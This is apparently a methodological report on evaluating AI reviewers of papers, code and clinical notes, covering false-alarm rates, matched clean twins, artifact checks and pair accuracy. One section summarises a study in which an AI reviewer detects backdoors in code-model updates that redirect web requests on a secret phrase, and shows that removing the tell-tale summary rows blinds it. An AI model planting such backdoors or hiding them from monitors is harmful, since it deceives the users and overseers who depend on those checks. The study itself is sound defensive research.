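The long prompt looks better on every row except the last. It roughly halved the number of general objections, which are rarely wrong, so mathematical objections made up a larger share of the total.

The table doesn't give the usual false-alarm rate, which could be close to 100% with either prompt if any objection counts. If only false objections count, the rate depends on how they are spread across the papers. The 12 false flags could all be on one paper or on 12 different ones. If flags fell at random, about eight of the 15 papers would have at least one of the 12, and about seven would have at least one of the nine.

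These measures suit different users. An author deciding whether to believe an objection needs the share of flags that are false, preferably broken down by type. Someone estimating how much time reviewers will waste will find the number of false flags per paper more useful. An editor who holds back every paper with a serious objection needs the share of sound papers that receive one. Publishing the number of flags and false flags for each paper would let readers calculate all three.

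### When every unmatched finding counts as false

Song's study of cross-model review tested whether a second review helps more when a different model does it. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items in Korean (code modules, tutorials and presentation scripts) and inserted five errors into each. The study included no untouched copies. It counted any finding that matched none of the planted errors as false, without adjudication, even if the finding identified a real defect that Claude had introduced by accident.

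Under this rule, precision was between 21% and 35% in the ten set-ups, but nobody knows how many of the "false" findings were right. In the cross-model reviews, the reviewers had labelled 55% of these findings major or critical. The same rule would have counted all 106 flags in Skepthical's reviews of untouched astrophysics papers as false, instead of three.

Some of Song's conclusions don't depend on the rule. One fresh Claude session and one GPT-5.4 review together caught 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh Claude sessions, and this comparison uses only catches. (The mixed pair's advantage over two GPT-5.4 reviews was about 4 points and not statistically significant.)

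F1 is more vulnerable because every unmatched finding lowers it. Only one set-up had a significantly lower F1 than a single fresh Claude session. In that set-up, Claude reviewed the item a second time in the same conversation, with instructions to focus on parts it hadn't mentioned before. Those instructions could well lead it to real defects that nobody planted, which the rule would count as false. But the second pass also caught fewer planted errors (23% against 27%), so the rule can't explain the whole difference.

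SWR-Bench uses the same rule despite its carefully chosen controls. The best tool, PR-Review running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, made about 1,320 comments on the 1,000 pull requests, and about 1,100 of them matched no listed change. Zeng and colleagues conclude that false positives are the main obstacle to using such tools. They also acknowledge that human reviewers often disagree about maintainability, which about two thirds of the listed changes concern. Some of the 1,100 comments may therefore be suggestions that another reviewer would have welcomed.

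Zeng and colleagues don't report results for the clean pull requests separately. Comparing the share of clean pull requests that received a comment with the share of faulty ones that did would have shown whether the tools respond to faults or comment on everything.

Other benchmarks avoid this rule or soften its effect. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), a study of AI code review, reports no precision because a comment missing from the answer key may still be valid. *CodeReviewBench* grouped the unmatched comments from 20 tools and looked for concerns that at least three independent families of tools had raised. This is an easy way to decide which comments to check first, but agreement doesn't prove that a comment is right, since the tools may have learned the same mistakes. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) reports the share of comments that are actionable alongside the share of known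 defects caught. An actionable comment can still be a matter of taste, so the actionable share is a better measure of a review's usefulness than of false alarms.

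## Building a matched clean twin for each faulty item

Even carefully checked clean controls can make a test too easy if they differ from the faulty items in ways unrelated to the fault. Suppose an AI model inserts a fabricated coefficient into each of 50 analyses and nobody edits the other 50. The edited analyses may run slightly longer, round numbers differently or refer to a table that no longer exists. A reviewer that flagged every analysis with such a trace could get a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate without checking any coefficients.

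Researchers call these traces artifacts, and they are hard to avoid when an AI model writes the faults. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a benchmark of AI peer review, acknowledges that its machine-written contradictions may have unnatural wording that makes them easier to recognise than genuine errors. It argues that this can only help the reviewers, so their poor scores still reveal a weakness, and every system did even worse on real mistakes. That is a fair defence of low scores, but it doesn't support high scores, or rankings of reviewers, since some may be better than others at spotting the wording.

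The best protection is to give each faulty item a matched clean twin, which differs from it only in the fault.

### Clues in language benchmarks

Researchers on language models found this problem years before anyone tested AI reviewers. In natural language inference, a model classifies whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the second sentences for the main test sets. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier using only the second sentence, so it should have done no better than always choosing the most common answer. It got 67% right on one test set, where that strategy would have scored 34%, and 52% to 54% on the two parts of another, where the strategy would have scored 35%.

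The workers' shortcuts left clues to the answers. They often made a contradiction by adding "nobody" or "never", or by mentioning a cat, probably because many of the photo captions were about dogs. Sentences that neither followed from the caption nor contradicted it tended to be longer. Models that read both sentences also benefited from these clues. The best of the three that Gururangan and colleagues retested answered 93% of the items that the simple classifier could solve correctly, but only 73% of the rest.

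Deleting the easy items may not solve the problem. If the makers remove every contradiction that contains "no", the word will appear mostly in the other two classes and become a new clue. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such features across the classes instead.

Code benchmarks have artifacts too. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) reports on a classifier that looked for security vulnerabilities using only the number of times each word appeared in a function. Its F1 on one popular dataset was 0.86, compared with 0.96 for the best detector. On another, its F1 was 0.11, compared with 0.48 for the best detector, so the word counts in that dataset probably contain fewer clues.

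Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed a way to make something close to a matched twin. Experts change an existing test item slightly so that the right answer changes, for example by turning "two dogs" into "three dogs" in a description of a photo. Both versions share a topic, a style and nearly all their words, so a model can't use those features to find the answer. The experts don't look at any model's output while editing, because doing so could bias their edits toward that model's quirks.

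On ten datasets, the models scored 5 to 26 points lower on the edited items. One model that judged descriptions of photos fell from 76% to 61% and got every version right in only 30% of the sets. People did about as well on the edited items as on the originals in three of the four datasets where Gardner and colleagues tested them, and lost 7 points in the fourth, so the edits had not simply made the questions much harder. A model that fails such items lacks the skill, but one that passes may lack it too, since nobody can write every possible edit.

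The versions in a contrast set still differ in that someone has edited only one of them. This hardly matters when the edit is a single word in a short sentence, but it matters more when an AI model has rewritten six passages of a paper, so the clean twin needs editing as well.

### Making the pair

The procedure has five steps:

1. Take an item and check that it is sound.
2. Have an editor, human or AI, insert one fault and change everything that depends on it.
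3. Give the original to the same editor again, with instructions to rework the same passages to a similar extent without changing their meaning.
4. Check that the faulty version contains the fault and that the twin doesn't.
5. Remove file names, comments, tracked changes, timestamps and version histories that would tell the two apart.

If the editor changes a number in one place but not elsewhere, the test measures whether the reviewer notices a contradiction, which a simple program may be able to do. He, Liu and Chen (2026), in *From Prose to Properties*, planted 553 faults in the results tables of research papers, so that the tables contradicted the papers' claims. Their rule-based checker, which had each claim in a machine-readable form, caught all 553 and raised no false alarms on 19 valid controls. Two AI judges caught 342 and 319. These faults suit a test of consistency checking, but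 a competent fraudster would also have changed the claims to match the tables.

The type of fault determines how much of the rest of the paper should be edited to match. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, wanted results that no longer supported the papers' conclusions, so in one paper their AI editor lowered a consistency score from 0.907 to 0.807 and left the conclusion unchanged. For a fabricated result, the conclusion has to change too, and only the data and the script should remain inconsistent with it.

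With AI agents, test makers can insert one error and let the agent produce the later steps, which then follow from the error without any editing. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, intercepted an agent's first tool call, replaced one value with a wrong one, such as Manchester instead of London, and let the agent continue. But the makers have to label each run afterwards, because by Gurram's automatic check, 25.5% of the runs with an inserted error still came out right and 52.4% of the runs without one came out wrong.

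The twin should go through the same later steps as the faulty version. *MemDoctor* (2026), a study of errors in AI agents' memories, does this for systems that keep merging old records. It inserts an error into a merged record in the faulty version, only reorders that record in the control, and then puts both versions through every later merge. Dycke and Gurevych matched their versions less closely. They used GPT-4o-mini to insert faults and Phi-4 to make harmless changes, such as switching between British and American spelling, and the two models may leave different traces in the text.

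To check the labels, a program can compare each version with the original and catch edits that changed nothing, but someone who knows the subject has to judge whether a change is a fault. Dycke and Gurevych had three NLP researchers check a sample of their faulty papers. The researchers judged that 90% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness and 91% were plausible, though their agreement about soundness was low. Stored answer keys need checking too. In Gurram's benchmark, the stored list of correct tool calls contradicted the task in 360 of 945 cases, largely because the program that wrote the tasks had drawn some of the values a second time for the key.

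### A fabricated coefficient

Suppose a short analysis of 2,000 pupils asks whether those with more hours of tutoring got higher test scores. The original contains a report, a dataset and a script. When the script runs, it gives a coefficient of 0.21 points per hour with a standard error of 0.15. The editor fabricates a coefficient of 0.41 and reworks the same passages for the twin:

| Part of the analysis | Original | Faulty version | Clean twin |
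|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | We find no clear link between tutoring and scores. | In our data, pupils with more tutoring scored higher. | In our data, tutoring had no clear link with scores. |
| Results table, coefficient (95% interval) | 0.21 (−0.08 to 0.50) | 0.41 (0.12 to 0.70) | 0.21 (−0.08 to 0.50) |
| Results text | Ten more hours go with 2.1 more points, p = 0.16. | Ten extra hours go with 4.1 more points (p = 0.006). | Ten extra hours go with 2.1 more points (p = 0.16). |
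| Coefficient from running the script | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The editor has also recalculated the interval, the p-value and the effect of ten hours, so the faulty report is internally consistent. A reviewer can prove the fabrication only by running the script. Both edited versions have the new phrase "ten extra hours" and the new brackets, so a reviewer can't use either to tell which version is faulty.

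If a saved log of the script's output still shows 0.21 in the faulty version, the reviewer can find the fabrication by reading that one file. The makers can allow this or delete the log from both versions. Deleting it only from the faulty version would create a difference between the versions other than the fabrication.

One clue remains even in this careful pair. The faulty report has a statistically significant result and the twin doesn't. If every fabrication in the suite ran in this direction, a reviewer could simply flag significant results. The makers can fabricate in both directions, turning some real effects into null results. They can also balance the clue exactly by altering a copy of the data so that the script really does produce 0.41, and then combining each report with each dataset:

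| | Data that produce 0.21 | Data that produce 0.41 |
|---|---|---|
| Report with 0.21 | Clean | Faulty |
| Report with 0.41 | Faulty | Clean |

Each report now appears once in a clean item and once in a faulty one, and so does each dataset, so the reviewer can't infer the label from a report alone, even if it was clumsily edited. The reviewer has to compare the report with the data, which is the skill under test. This works for any fault that is a mismatch between two parts of an item.

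### What untouched originals add

Suites that have twins should still include some untouched originals, because comparing them with the twins shows how the reviewer reacts to editing. Suppose a reviewer flags 10% of the originals, 25% of the twins and 70% of the faulty versions. The flag rate is 60 points higher for the faulty versions than for the originals, but editing alone accounts for 15 of those points, leaving 45 for the faults.

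A gap between originals and twins probably means that the reviewer is reacting to traces of the editing or that the "harmless" edits introduced real faults. Reading the flags on the twins should show which. If there is no gap in a reasonably large sample, untouched originals can serve as clean controls for that reviewer, which saves the work of making more twins.

Dycke and Gurevych gave 12 automatic reviewers 133 papers, along with 391 faulty versions and 540 harmlessly edited ones. For a sample of the papers, they compared each reviewer's review of the original with its review of a harmlessly edited copy. Only 27% to 57% of the points made in either review appeared in both, depending on the reviewer. Someone who compared only the originals with the faulty versions would have seen the reviews change a lot and might have credited the reviewers with noticing the faults.

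None of the 12 reviewers became significantly more critical after a faulty edit than after a harmless one in score, tone or attention to soundness. A simulated reviewer that always mentioned the fault showed a significant difference, so the measures could detect a clear response. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably do better. The design is still useful, though it can't separate the effect of editing from random variation between runs. Reviewing some originals twice would separate the two.

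### Checking for artifacts

One quick check can show whether a suite's pairs still contain clues to which item is faulty. The makers train a simple classifier on surface features, such as length, punctuation, number of digits and word frequencies, using some of the pairs. They then test whether it can pick the faulty item in each remaining pair. Both items in a pair have to be in the training set or both in the test set, or the classifier could benefit from having seen one of them.

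The other check uses a capable reviewer but withholds the information needed to see the fault. In the tutoring example, the reviewer would get the two reports without the data or the script and would have to pick the fabricated one.

Both should be right about half the time. With 100 pairs, 61 or more correct picks is significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test, because guessing would produce a result at least that far from 50 less than 5% of the time. A lower score doesn't prove that the pairs are free of artifacts, because a classifier that could really pick the faulty member 60% of the time would get 61 or more right slightly less than half the time.

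In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) ran a version of the check that withheld information from AI judges. The study tested six judges on 416 faulty records of AI agents working in a simulated hospital record system. Ghafouri made each faulty record from a correct one and, if the agent's final answer mentioned a value that the fault affected, such as a dose, changed the answer to match. When the judges saw only the task and the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records.

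Faults that left the answer unchanged can't reveal artifacts, because the judges received the same text for the faulty and correct versions, as in Mohammadi's suite. When the fault changed the answer, the judges flagged the faulty records only 1 percentage point more often than the correct ones (95% interval −5 to 6), so the wording of the altered answers apparently did little to reveal the faults. With the full records, the difference across all faults was 75 points, so the evidence for the faults was in the records, as it should be.

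Ghafouri also made 60 controls with harmless edits, either reordering fields or adding a trailing zero to a number, and these edits had little effect on the results. Most of the faults were more drastic, such as ordering a drug for the wrong patient, so these controls are a weaker check than a clean twin for every fault would have been.

If the score is well above 50%, the makers should find out why. A reviewer without the data might pick the right report because a tutoring effect is implausibly large, which is a legitimate reason for suspicion. If it cites odd phrasing or a missing table instead, the makers should change the editing process and remake the pairs. Dropping only the pairs that the classifier solved could create new clues, as it did with the word "no".

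### A bug that the numbers concealed

Artifact checks can't detect a pair that is broken on both sides. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, describes such a case in data collected in July 2026. An AI model read Turkish passages and wrote a true and a false answer for each, and three AI judges had to tell them apart. The program mistakenly applied the judges' five-token output limit, enough for "A" or "B", to the model that wrote the answers.

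The false answers averaged 2.1 words, compared with 20.0 after the repair. In a manual check, 81% began with a truncated pleasantry along the lines of "Of course", and 12% were word-for-word copies of the true answer, which made the question impossible. None was a proper false answer. One judge, GLM-5.2, had a "selection accuracy" of 0.61 on the broken items and 1.00 on the repaired ones. (Ballı's methods section defines selection as how often a judge makes the same choice when the answers get new labels. A separate measure of how often GLM-5.2 chose the true answer also rose, from 0.845 to 0.99.)

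Before finding the bug, Ballı had taken the low score for a real weakness in Turkish. The result held up when the sample grew from 50 items to 500, and it seemed to fit what was known about the judge's training data. When a different model wrote the answers, the judge's score rose to 1.00 because those answers came through separate code that had no such limit. At the time, the rise looked like evidence of an interaction between the writer and the judge.

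Comparing true with false answers would not have revealed the bug either, because the true answers also averaged about two words. A classifier that used only length would have scored near 50% and falsely reassured the makers. Reading 20 of the items exposed the problem.

Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 raw items from every combination of model, language and prompt before calculating anything, and reporting their average length. If 30% of the items are broken, reading 13 gives a 99% chance of seeing at least one broken item. If only 10% are broken, reading 15 gives about a 79% chance, so test makers who expect rarer defects need to read more.

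Automatic checks work better when a fixed rule creates the fault. Ballı ran a program that was supposed to change a number in each of 50 sentences, but made it silently skip 20. Comparing each sentence with its original revealed all 20 skipped sentences. The same comparison works for a planted fault in a paper or a code module, though it can confirm only that the text has changed.

### Removing the evidence

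Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested whether a reviewer was responding to the fault. The items were updates to a small code-writing model. Some contained a backdoor, a hidden rule that sent web requests to a different address whenever the prompt included a secret phrase. The reviewer, GPT-6 Astra, read a one-page summary of how the model's weights had changed and a brief describing what the update was supposed to do. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and 7 of 320 ordinary clean ones.

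Bulut then removed the rows of the summary that showed the backdoor, and the reviewer flagged none of the 47. When Bulut removed the same number of other rows, it flagged 41. The other rows were slightly less prominent on average, but that can hardly explain such a large gap, so the flags evidently depended on the rows that showed the backdoor. Twenty reviews with no summary all produced a suspicion score of exactly 50 out of 100, so the prompt itself didn't bias the reviewer either way. The summaries carried only random identifiers, so file names couldn't reveal the answer.

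Makers of other suites can use the same method. In the tutoring example, they could withhold the script from one group of reviews and an unrelated file of similar size from another. The fault should go uncaught only in the group without the script.

The study also included clean lookalikes. Bulut trained two kinds of harmless update on answers that contained the suspicious web address as often as the backdoored updates' answers did, but only for tasks that asked for that address. The reviewer flagged 2 of 320 updates of one kind and 3 of 320 of the other. However, only 2 of the 736 summaries that Bulut made for such updates contained the suspicious word, so, as Bulut acknowledges, the result shows more about the summary than about the reviewer. A lookalike has to resemble the faulty item in the material that the reviewer reads, whereas these resembled the backdoored updates in their training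 data, which the reviewer never saw.

Changing the brief produced a much closer match. The reviewer saw the summaries of the same 47 backdoored updates again, and flagged only one when the brief allowed the change of address, but 42 when the brief allowed a change to a different address. The summaries were the same both times, so no artifact in them could explain the difference. When the fault is breaking an instruction, changing the instruction may be the cleanest way to make a twin.

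### Where twins fail

A good twin removes clues, but it doesn't make the fault realistic, and Mahmud's artificial bugs were easier to catch than the real ones.

Faults of omission are difficult to pair. Test makers can delete a sentence that explains how a study measured its main outcome, and for the twin delete an unimportant sentence of the same length. This controls for length and for awkward joins in the text, but the faulty version may still look exactly like an honest paper. Litvak deleted a paper's preregistration details and no AI system flagged the omission, but nothing in the text showed that the details had ever existed, and many sound studies have no preregistration. Deletions can be hard to spot even when the original is available. Litvak cites *AbsenceBench*, a 2025 test in which models received both the original and the edited document and did badly at identifying what was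 missing.

Omissions are easier to test when something else in the item calls for the missing part. In 38 of Ghafouri's records, the agent ordered a treatment without the laboratory check that had to come first. The judges flagged 95% of these on average when they saw the full record. By contrast, Ghafouri cites a study of AI-written clinical notes in which judges detected added or altered content but were near chance on omissions. A suite can therefore include omissions if its makers can point to what in the item should have alerted the reviewer.

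Fraud that runs through a whole work has no clean twin. If a researcher invented every row of a dataset, there is no sound original to edit, and an honest dataset on the same question would differ in thousands of values. Test makers can still match an invented study with a real one on topic, length and format, but a reviewer could then be reacting to any of the remaining differences when it flags a study. Test makers therefore need many such matches and should rely more on the artifact checks. A high score on single edits is weak evidence that a reviewer would notice a wholly invented study, because all the parts of such a study may agree with each other.

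Even a perfectly matched pair fails as a test if the reviewer can find the fault by comparing the two items. In an earlier experiment that Bulut describes, an AI reviewer that received both models in each pair identified the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it judged each model alone, it flagged only 2 of 17 backdoored models.

An AI reviewer should get a faulty item and its clean twin in separate, fresh sessions. Human reviewers remember what they have read, so it is safer to split the pairs between two groups. One group gets the faulty versions of half the pairs and the clean twins of the other half, and the other group gets the rest. Each reviewer then sees equal numbers of faulty and clean items and never sees the same analysis twice.

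## Scoring matched pairs

When every faulty item has a clean twin, a tester can score pairs as well as single items. The reviewer still judges each item alone in a fresh session, and the tester puts the two verdicts together afterwards. A pair then has one of four outcomes:

- **Both right:** the reviewer flags the faulty item and clears its twin.
- **Both flagged:** it flags the faulty item and the twin.
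- **Both cleared:** it clears the faulty item and the twin.
- **Both wrong:** it clears the faulty item and flags the twin.

Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which both verdicts are right.

*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) used these outcomes to test whether models can find security holes in code. Its benchmark, PrimeVul, pairs a vulnerable function with the same function after a security patch, and the two versions share at least 80% of their text. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step about 564 such pairs, it got both verdicts right for 73 and both wrong for 47. It flagged both versions of 306 pairs and cleared both versions of 138, so it gave the two versions the same verdict in 79% of pairs.

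### How the outcomes relate to the ordinary rates

Suppose that the 50 sound analyses in the running example are the twins of the 50 with a fabricated coefficient. The reviewer flags 40 of the faulty analyses and 15 of the twins, but these totals don't settle how many pairs it got right. Here are three possibilities:

| Outcome | As many pairs right as possible | Verdicts independent | As few pairs right as possible |
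|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 35 | 28 | 25 |
| Both flagged | 5 | 12 | 15 |
| Both cleared | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 3 | 0 |

Let R be the share of pairs with both verdicts right, W the share with both wrong and B the share with both items flagged. The catch rate is R + B and the false-alarm rate is W + B. Youden's J is the difference between them, so

J = R − W.

In all three columns, J is 25/50, or 0.5.

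A pair counts as right only if the reviewer catches the fault and clears the twin, so pair accuracy can't exceed the lower of the catch rate and the specificity. It can't be lower than J, because W is never negative. In this example, the catch rate is 80% and the specificity is 70%, so pair accuracy is between 50% and 70%. If the two verdicts are independent, it equals the product of the two rates, 80% × 70% = 56%.

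The upper limit matters most for a reviewer that flags too much. In Mahmud's hardware test, GPT-4.1 caught 98% of the buggy modules but cleared only 41% of the correct ones, so its pair accuracy of 40% was close to the 41% maximum. The limits are closer together for a strong reviewer. A balanced accuracy of 90% puts pair accuracy between 80% and 90%, whereas a balanced accuracy of 55% allows anything from 10% to 55%, depending on the reviewer's bias toward flagging or clearing and on how often its correct verdicts fall in the same pair.

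The identity assumes that the tester calculates the rates and the outcomes from the same items. If the tester drops an unreadable reply, they must also drop the other half of the pair.

### Why the two verdicts tend to agree

Pair accuracy is usually lower than the product of catch rate and specificity, because the two versions in a pair share nearly all their text. Anything besides the planted fault that makes the analysis look suspicious, such as an unusual method, appears in both versions, so a reviewer tends to flag both or neither.

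Suppose that 25 of the 50 pairs look ordinary and 25 look odd. In the ordinary pairs, the reviewer flags 60% of the faulty analyses and none of the twins. In the odd pairs, it flags all the faulty analyses and 60% of the twins. Overall, it still flags 80% of the faulty analyses and 30% of the twins, but it gets only 15 ordinary pairs and 10 odd pairs right, and this total of 25 is the lowest possible with those rates.

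If the reviewer's two verdicts on each pair had been independent, it would have got both right in 28 pairs and both wrong in 3, instead of 25 and 0. Agreement between the verdicts always lowers these two counts by the same amount, so it reduces pair accuracy but leaves J unchanged.

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, measured how often 68 models gave the same verdict on a vulnerable function and its patched version. Each model judged 1,000 such pairs, drawn from PrimeVul and other sources. For 64 of the models, the two verdicts matched significantly more often than independent verdicts would have. Three of the other four flagged nearly every function, which left almost no variation to analyse.

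Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the text common to both versions determines the verdict. This fairly describes the 37 models whose J they couldn't distinguish from zero, but is too strong for the best ones. Grok 4.3 gave the two versions different verdicts in 29% of pairs, and 87% of those differences were in the right direction.

### Fifteen models on clinical notes

In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti gave 15 open-weight models 680 pairs of clinical notes. Both notes in a pair describe the same case, but one contains an error, such as the wrong bacterium. The pairs came from four test sets, two in English, one in Chinese and one in Japanese. Each model judged every note separately under four set-ups, which combined a neutral or cautious prompt with deterministic or more random output.

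Averaged over the test sets and set-ups, 13 of the 15 models had a pair accuracy below 25%. The table shows eight of the 15, with J calculated from their average rates:

| Model | Catch rate | Specificity | J | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-32B | 69.4% | 51.4% | 0.208 | 28.0% |
| UltraMedical 70B | 47.0% | 73.5% | 0.205 | 25.7% |
| MedGemma 27B | 61.2% | 56.0% | 0.172 | 23.1% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 63.6% | 51.4% | 0.150 | 20.0% |
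| UltraMedical 8B | 43.4% | 65.0% | 0.084 | 20.0% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 85.2% | 21.0% | 0.062 | 10.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 88.8% | 10.9% | −0.003 | 7.1% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 94.2% | 7.2% | 0.014 | 4.6% |

On the largest English set, the three models with the highest F1 scores (Gemma 3-4B, Llama 3.2-3B and Mistral 7B) also had the three lowest pair accuracies, all below 6%. Across the 60 combinations of model and test set, models that flagged more notes tended to have a higher F1 (a correlation of 0.85) and a lower pair accuracy (−0.49). A hospital that chose a model by F1 could easily end up with one that flags nearly every note.

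Zhang and Beheshti also ran one proprietary model, GPT-5 mini, on that English set. Its pair accuracy was 42.3%, compared with 24.3% for the best open-weight model.

A model's bias could change with the language or the prompt. Qwen 3-8B flagged 36% of the Chinese notes and 69% of the Japanese ones. On at least one test set, seven models flagged most notes with the neutral prompt but fewer than 40% with the cautious one. Llama 3.1-70B's pair accuracy on the smaller English set ranged from 9% to 45% across the four set-ups, so a figure from one prompt can be badly misleading.

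The models also had to quote the text they objected to, and they often quoted the right sentence while getting the pair wrong. Zhang and Beheshti took the largest English set and looked at the pairs in which a model had flagged both notes. On average, the quotation from the faulty note matched the planted error in 69% of these pairs, compared with about 13% for a randomly chosen sentence. In 38% of these pairs, the model quoted the critical sentence from both notes, objecting to the wrong bacterium in one and the right bacterium in the other.

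Suites that credit a catch when the reviewer points to the right place would credit these models on the faulty notes. But the models may have flagged the sentence with the diagnosis only because it is a natural place to look for an error. Only the clean twin shows that they flag that sentence even when it contains no error.

### What a pair accuracy below 25% means

Zhang and Beheshti describe 25% as the level of random discrimination and conclude that 13 models fell below it. A reviewer that flips a coin for each item does get both verdicts right in a quarter of pairs. But most poor reviewers don't flag half of what they read. A reviewer that flags every item with the same probability p, whether or not it is faulty, gets

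both right = both wrong = p(1 − p).

This is highest, at 25%, when p is 50%, and falls to 9% when p is 90%, so this kind of guessing can score at most 25% on average. A pair accuracy clearly above 25% is good evidence that a reviewer can tell faulty items from clean ones, but a lower accuracy doesn't show that the reviewer lacks this ability.

Consider a reviewer that catches 95% of faults and has an 80% false-alarm rate. On 100 pairs, its results might be:

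| Both right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 78 | 3 | 2 |

The reviewer's pair accuracy is 17%, well below 25%. But when its two verdicts differ, they are right 17 times and wrong twice. If it couldn't tell the items apart, it would be equally likely to err in either direction, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tries. The reviewer can therefore tell them apart, though weakly (J is 0.15), and it flags far too many items.

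Several of the clinical models are in this position. MedGemma 27B and Llama 3.1-70B have pair accuracies below 25%, but their J values of 0.17 and 0.15 are much too large to be luck with 680 pairs. Llama 3.1-70B also has the same pair accuracy as UltraMedical 8B and nearly twice the J. Zhang and Beheshti's broader point still holds, because ten of the 15 models have a J below 0.1, but their results don't show that 13 of the 15 did worse than chance.

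Zhang and Beheshti say that 25% is a special case and offer a more general reference, the ratio of pair accuracy to the product of catch rate and specificity. But this ratio measures how strongly the two verdicts depend on each other, so it can't show whether a reviewer discriminates. A coin flip scores 1, which is higher than the 0.90 scored by GPT-5 mini, the best model in the study.

Ding and colleagues interpreted their PrimeVul results the same way. GPT-4 got both verdicts right for 73 pairs and a random guesser did so for 128, so they judged GPT-4 no better than guessing. But the random guesser got both verdicts wrong for 139 pairs, and GPT-4 for only 47. Chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 73 to 47 about 2% of the time, so GPT-4 probably did discriminate, although with a J of 0.05 it would have been of little use.

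Cichoń and Dmitruk reject the coin as a baseline for this reason and use R − W, which they call the net score. Of their 68 models, 65 had a pair accuracy below 25%, but 27 of those 65 had a net score clearly above zero. Four of the models show what pair accuracy leaves out:

| Model | Both right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Both wrong | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 0.217 |
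| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 0.095 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 0.158 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 0.092 |

The small Qwen model beats Claude Opus 4.8 on pair accuracy and scores nearly twice as high as GPT-5.2. But in about a third of the pairs where Qwen gave the two versions different verdicts, it flagged the clean version and passed the faulty one, compared with a tenth for Opus. Opus has a much higher J than Qwen, and GPT-5.2's J is level with Qwen's.

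Pair accuracy therefore punishes bias as well as weak discrimination. The reviewer with 95% catches and 80% false alarms has a d′ of about 0.8. With independent verdicts, its pair accuracy would be 19%. If it kept the same d′ but moved its criterion to the midpoint, it would catch 66% of faults, flag 34% of clean items and get about 43% of pairs right. (J, which also depends partly on readiness to flag, would rise from 0.15 to 0.31.)

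Someone who must use a reviewer's verdicts unchanged may well want a score that penalizes both weaknesses. A team that can change the prompt or the cut-off needs to know which weakness the reviewer has, and the four outcomes show this better than pair accuracy alone.

A low J can also mean that the items don't contain enough information. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that whether a function is safe often depends on the rest of the program, such as whether other code has already checked its inputs. This may partly explain why scores on PrimeVul have improved little. GPT-4 got 13% of pairs right in 2024, and seven models that Cichoń and Dmitruk ran in 2026 got 7% to 18%.

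Missing context is probably not the whole explanation, though. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier on models' internal activations, and it typically ranked the vulnerable version above the patched one in 78% of pairs of similar length. The written verdicts of six models, scored the same way but on all the pairs, got 50% to 57% right. The classifier seems to have learned to recognise code that patches add, since it did little better than chance when the patch removed code.

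### Showing both items at once

A tester could instead show the reviewer both items and ask which one is faulty. This is a different and usually easier task, because the reviewer only has to decide which item is more suspicious, not how much suspicion justifies a flag, and whatever looks odd in both versions cancels out. The reviewer with 95% catches and 80% false alarms got 17% of pairs right when it judged the items separately. When shown both, it should pick the faulty item in just over 70% of pairs, according to the formula that links d′ to the AUC, even without any benefit from the shared text.

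Mahmud tried both methods on the same 114 pairs of hardware modules. When the two modules were shown side by side, a model got credit only if it picked the correct one in both orders. Nine of the 12 models scored higher this way than on pair accuracy, four of them significantly. GPT-4.1 rose from 40% to 62% and Gemini 3.8 Flash from 87% to 97%.

Two models did worse. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, fell from 84% to 78%, partly because the prompt allowed the answer "neither", which the model gave 29 times. Llama 3.3 70B improved from 36% to 53%, but in 20 pairs it switched its choice when the modules changed places, usually favouring whichever came first.

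Separate scores can hide differences that a direct comparison reveals. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers, once by scoring each answer from 0 to 100 and once by comparing them directly. The separate scores tied in 60% of pairs, because the model used only about 20 different values. Direct comparisons tied in 4%. With each tie counted as half right, accuracy rose from 60.5% with separate scores to 80.6% with direct comparison. These answers differed in general quality, and none had a planted fault. But a reviewer that gives a faulty item and its clean twin the same score might still tell them apart in a direct comparison.

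Comparison has its own weaknesses. A reviewer that must choose will name a winner even when it has no preference. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small GPT models gave pairs of answers nearly identical scores on average, yet picked winners when asked to compare them, and often changed their pick when asked again. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites evidence that comparison makes both human and AI judges more easily swayed by superficial traits such as length and tone.

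Function length would often give away the answer in pairs built from security patches. In the pairs that Cichoń and Dmitruk used, the patched function was longer 87.5% of the time, so a reviewer could be right that often by always picking the shorter function as the vulnerable one. Length helps much less when a reviewer sees only one function at a time.

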